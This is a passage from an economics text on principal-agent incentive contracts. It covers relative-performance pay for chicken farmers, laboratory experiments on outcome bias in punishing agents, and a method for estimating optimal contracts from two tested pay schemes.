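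Suppose the farmer gets a base fee of 5 cents a pound plus half of any saving relative to the average cost. If his cost is 28 cents and the average is 30, he earns 6 cents. If a heat wave adds 3 cents to everybody's costs, he still beats the average by 2 cents and still earns 6. The contract subtracts the full peer average, which is nearly the best way to filter out luck that all the farmers share when there are many peers. In the earlier example of shared luck, the best weight on the average of ten peers would be about 0.98.

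Charles Knoeber and Walter Thurman tested tournament theory on such farmers in 1994, using records from a company that had switched from paying by rank to paying by distance from the average. The theory predicts that raising every prize equally will not change performance, because only the gaps between prizes reward effort. It also predicts that more able farmers will take fewer risks, and that companies will try to avoid contests between farmers of very different ability, which discourage both the strong and the weak. Knoeber and Thurman found support for these predictions. In a later article, they found that the contracts moved most of the risk of chicken farming from farmers to processors, largely by protecting farmers from price changes.

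Farming avoids several of the problems that arise with executives. The farmers raise birds for the same company and don't compete for customers, and a farmer can do little to harm a neighbor's flock. The company can also measure costs the same way for every farmer.

### Punishing bad luck when effort is visible

In an experiment, researchers can control what a principal knows, which they cannot do with a company's board. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, showed principals exactly how much effort an agent had made and tested whether they still blamed him for bad luck.

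In their main experiment, 266 students played principals and agents over 13 rounds, with new partners each round. A principal won 6 dollars if a die showed one of her winning numbers. She started with one winning number, and the agent could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. Each extra number was worth a dollar to her on average. She could then pay to reduce his earnings by up to 4 dollars, at 25 cents per dollar.

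The principal saw how many numbers the agent had bought before she decided on a punishment, so the result of the roll gave her no more information about his effort, and its z-value was zero. If she hadn't seen his choice, the result would have been evidence of his effort. A win is five times as likely if he bought four numbers as if he bought none, so comparing those two choices would give a z-value of 0.8 for a win and −4 for a loss.

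Principals punished bad luck anyway, taking about $1.50 from an agent after a loss and about $0.50 after a win. At the same level of effort, a loss raised the punishment by as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Punishment responded twice as strongly to effort when principals had to choose it before they learned the result. Outcome bias was therefore unfair and also weakened incentives. Punishing low effort did work. An extra dollar of punishment led agents who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy 0.12 more in the next round.

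Giving principals the chance to avoid the result did not help. Nearly 90% looked at it when it was free, and 30% paid to look. Agents understood the bias better. When they could decide whether the principal saw the result, they were nearly twice as likely to show her a win as a loss, and 64% were willing to pay to do so.

Outsiders with no stake in the roll punished bad luck just as heavily, so the bias did not come only from disappointment at losing. Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people take luck as a sign of character. They showed other participants an agent's effort and luck in one round and paid them to guess his average effort over all rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses by as much as a drop in effort of 0.25 standard deviations. For punishment, the equivalent drop was 1.4 standard deviations, so mistaken beliefs about character probably explain only part of the bias.

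*Good decision vs. good results* reports a similar pattern with investments. Principals knew the agent's strategy but judged the same decision differently depending on whether it succeeded. They were more satisfied with an agent who ignored their instructions and got lucky than with one who followed them and failed.

Such judgments can push agents towards bad decisions. Suppose one roll of a die determines the return on two investments. The first pays the number rolled. The second pays one more than the number rolled if it is between 1 and 5, and nothing if it is 6. The possible payments are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the first and 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the second, so the first is clearly better. But the second pays more on five rolls out of six. A principal who gives a bonus whenever the agent's choice turns out better than the alternative will lead him to choose the worse investment. *Outcome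 bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) reports an experiment based on choices like this, in which principals see both outcomes before they award a bonus.

These experiments do not test whether firms write the best contracts. Holmström's principal commits to a pay schedule in advance, while the laboratory principals judged the agent afterwards, and most had no financial reason to punish anyone. Their decisions were more like a board's decision to award a discretionary bonus or dismiss an executive. De Angelis and Grinstein report that discretionary awards make up about half of chief executives' pay on average. Outcome bias would lead boards both to reward executives for good luck and to dismiss them for bad luck, a combination that weak boards alone cannot explain. No study described here tests the outcome-bias explanation on directors.

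### What one pay experiment reveals

A firm can learn the missing likelihood ratios by changing its contract for some of its workers. Suppose that the call centre weakens the incentives of a randomly chosen group and that one worker in five in that group begins to slack. The principal doesn't know who slacks, but she sees the records of both groups:

| Record | Old contract | Test contract | Relative change | z-value |
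|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The relative change is the fall in a record's probability divided by its probability under the old contract. In every row it is exactly a fifth of the z-value. The principal has therefore found the z-values up to a common factor without seeing a group in which everybody slacks. She can rank the records and see that D is five times as strong as C.

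Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, develop this idea for continuous effort. A principal with data from two contracts can estimate the score by comparing the two distributions of output. The strength of the incentive under any contract is the covariance between the score and the utility of pay, which the principal can calculate given the workers' attitude to money. Changes in a contract affect effort only through this covariance, so the principal can use the difference in effort between the two contracts to predict the effect of any small change in the contract. For larger changes, Georgiadis and Powell also assume that the probability of each output level changes linearly with effort and that a 1% increase in the incentive always raises effort by the same percentage.

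They checked the method with an earlier experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. Online workers earned a dollar for taking part and scored a point each time they pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn. They had ten minutes, and between 532 and 566 workers tried each scheme:

| Extra pay | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
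| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 |

Georgiadis and Powell used the results of two incentive schemes to predict average output under each of the others. When the two schemes were both piece rates or both bonuses, the average error was 1.6%, compared with an average difference of 6.4% between schemes. Predictions of output under one piece rate from two others were off by 0.7%.

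Tests that compared a piece rate with a bonus were less reliable, and the worst prediction was off by 10.7%. Workers could see their score as they went, and many of those with a bonus stopped soon after 2,000 points. The method assumes that a worker chooses his effort once, so this bunching can look like information about how effort affects output. Holmström and Milgrom's salesperson, who eases off once he has met his target, would create the same problem.

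Georgiadis and Powell also calculated the contract that each test would recommend. On average, it captured about 68% of the extra profit available to a principal who knew everything about the workers. The two sets of these contracts shown in their online appendix pay the minimum up to a cutoff and then rise, which is the option-like shape that theory predicts when pay has a floor. The 68% comes from a model fitted to the same experiment, and nobody tried the recommended contracts on new workers.

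The key-pressing task may also have made prediction easy, because raising the piece rate from 1 to 10 cents per 100 points increased output by only 7%. Workers without any incentive still scored 1,521 points, whereas the basic model predicts no effort, so Georgiadis and Powell had to add a motive other than money. In a second experiment, which used data entry, output varied much more between schemes, by 32% on average. The average prediction error was 5%, and the recommended contracts captured about 75% of the possible gains.

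If a firm tried this on its own staff, employees who knew about the test might work less to make the new contract look bad, or resent colleagues who got better terms. Georgiadis and Powell assume that the test data are free of such distortions. They also assume that workers are identical and choose a single kind of effort, although they show how to extend the method to workers who differ and to several tasks. With several tasks, the principal may need more than one test contract, because a single test may not reveal how workers divide their effort.
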